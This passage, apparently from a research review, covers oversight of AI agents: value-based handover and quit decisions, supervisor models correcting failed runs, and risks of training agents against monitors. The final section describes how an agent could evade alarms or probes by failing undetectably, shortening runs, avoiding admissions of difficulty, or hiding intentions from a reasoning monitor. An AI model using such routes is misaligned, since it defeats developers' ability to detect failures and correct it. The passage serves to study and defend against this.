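| Run B | 20% | 10% | −0.60 | −0.85 | Quit |

A flag based on the agent's chance of success treats the two runs identically. Better calibration can't tell them apart, because it changes both estimates by the same amount.

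Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters, using agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. They returned each agent to the same point several times and tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. They trained simple programs to choose among the three and calculated each program's regret, the average value lost compared with the best choice. A program trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513. When they changed only the training label, so that the program predicted the value of handing over instead, regret fell to 0.094. At points where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%.

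In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when asked, the rule based on predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% succeeded. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. Handing over every task produced a 40% success rate. The live test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from quitting hopeless tasks and how much from better handovers. The benefit was much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

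An overseer who wants to rescue a task therefore needs both a value estimate and a prediction of how well the rescue would go. The prediction matters less to someone studying failures afterwards, who might learn as much from run B as from run A.

The timing and form of an intervention also matter. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave language models a failed run by a simulated office worker, also a language model, and let them replace one action. The worker then continued from there. To account for lucky recoveries, they subtracted the success rate when the worker repeated its original action and continued. In a second test, the supervising models watched the run without knowing how it would end and could intervene once, just before an irreversible action such as a refund.

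Four models were tested on the same 62 failed runs, both at explaining failures afterwards and at supervising live. Three did about equally well at both. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it explained failures afterwards but by only 30.6 when it supervised live. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions made the worker read something, which left the worker free to repeat its mistake later. The other supervisors more often corrected the faulty action. None of the four used a value estimate, but the result suggests that an earlier warning is not necessarily more useful. False alarms did little damage in this setting, even for the supervisor that intervened in 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded without it.

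### Training a model against the signal

All of these signals come from models that had no incentive to avoid them. If developers penalise an agent whenever an alarm fires, the agent can earn more reward by failing less often or by failing in ways the alarm doesn't detect, and the second may be easier to learn. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent could evade CURA by writing fewer tokens, avoiding phrases that admit difficulty and keeping its runs short. They recommend never training an agent against its monitor, and cite earlier work which found that training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning could lead the model to hide its intentions.

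Internal signals are subject to the same pressure. Training can shift the activations a probe reads while later layers compensate, so the probe's reading changes but the model's behavior doesn't. A value estimate would then stay high through a decision that should have lowered it.

Whether this pressure arises depends on how the training uses the estimate. POISE subtracts the predicted value from the reward, which shows how much better an answer did than expected. If the prediction depends only on the question, the model can't gain by changing it. If the prediction comes from the activity behind the same answer, then training maximises

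average reward − average predicted value,

which favours answers that look like failures to the probe. Choi and colleagues avoid this by having the model answer each question twice and using each answer's activity to predict the value for the other. When they left this step out, the model's average score on mathematics was 40.7, compared with 47.5 for a version whose probe read only the question. These scores measure the damage to the model and not to the probe's accuracy, but they show that a small change in how training uses a value estimate can matter a great deal.

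The pressure can also be indirect. If developers discard every run that triggers an alarm and train the next version on the rest, that version learns from the runs the alarm missed, even though the reward contains no penalty. Using a probe's score to choose the best of many candidates causes a milder version of the same problem, because the probe is more likely to have overrated the winner.

Even ordinary changes to an agent can make an alarm less reliable. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planner, CURA's false-alarm rate tripled at the old threshold. Retraining a probe or resetting a threshold on new runs corrects for such changes. This works less well when the agent has learned to evade the signal, because a failure will be labeled correctly in the new training data only if someone has detected it by other means. Developers can get some protection by keeping one probe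 out of training and selection and regularly comparing its estimates with the results of running the agent repeatedly from the same points.
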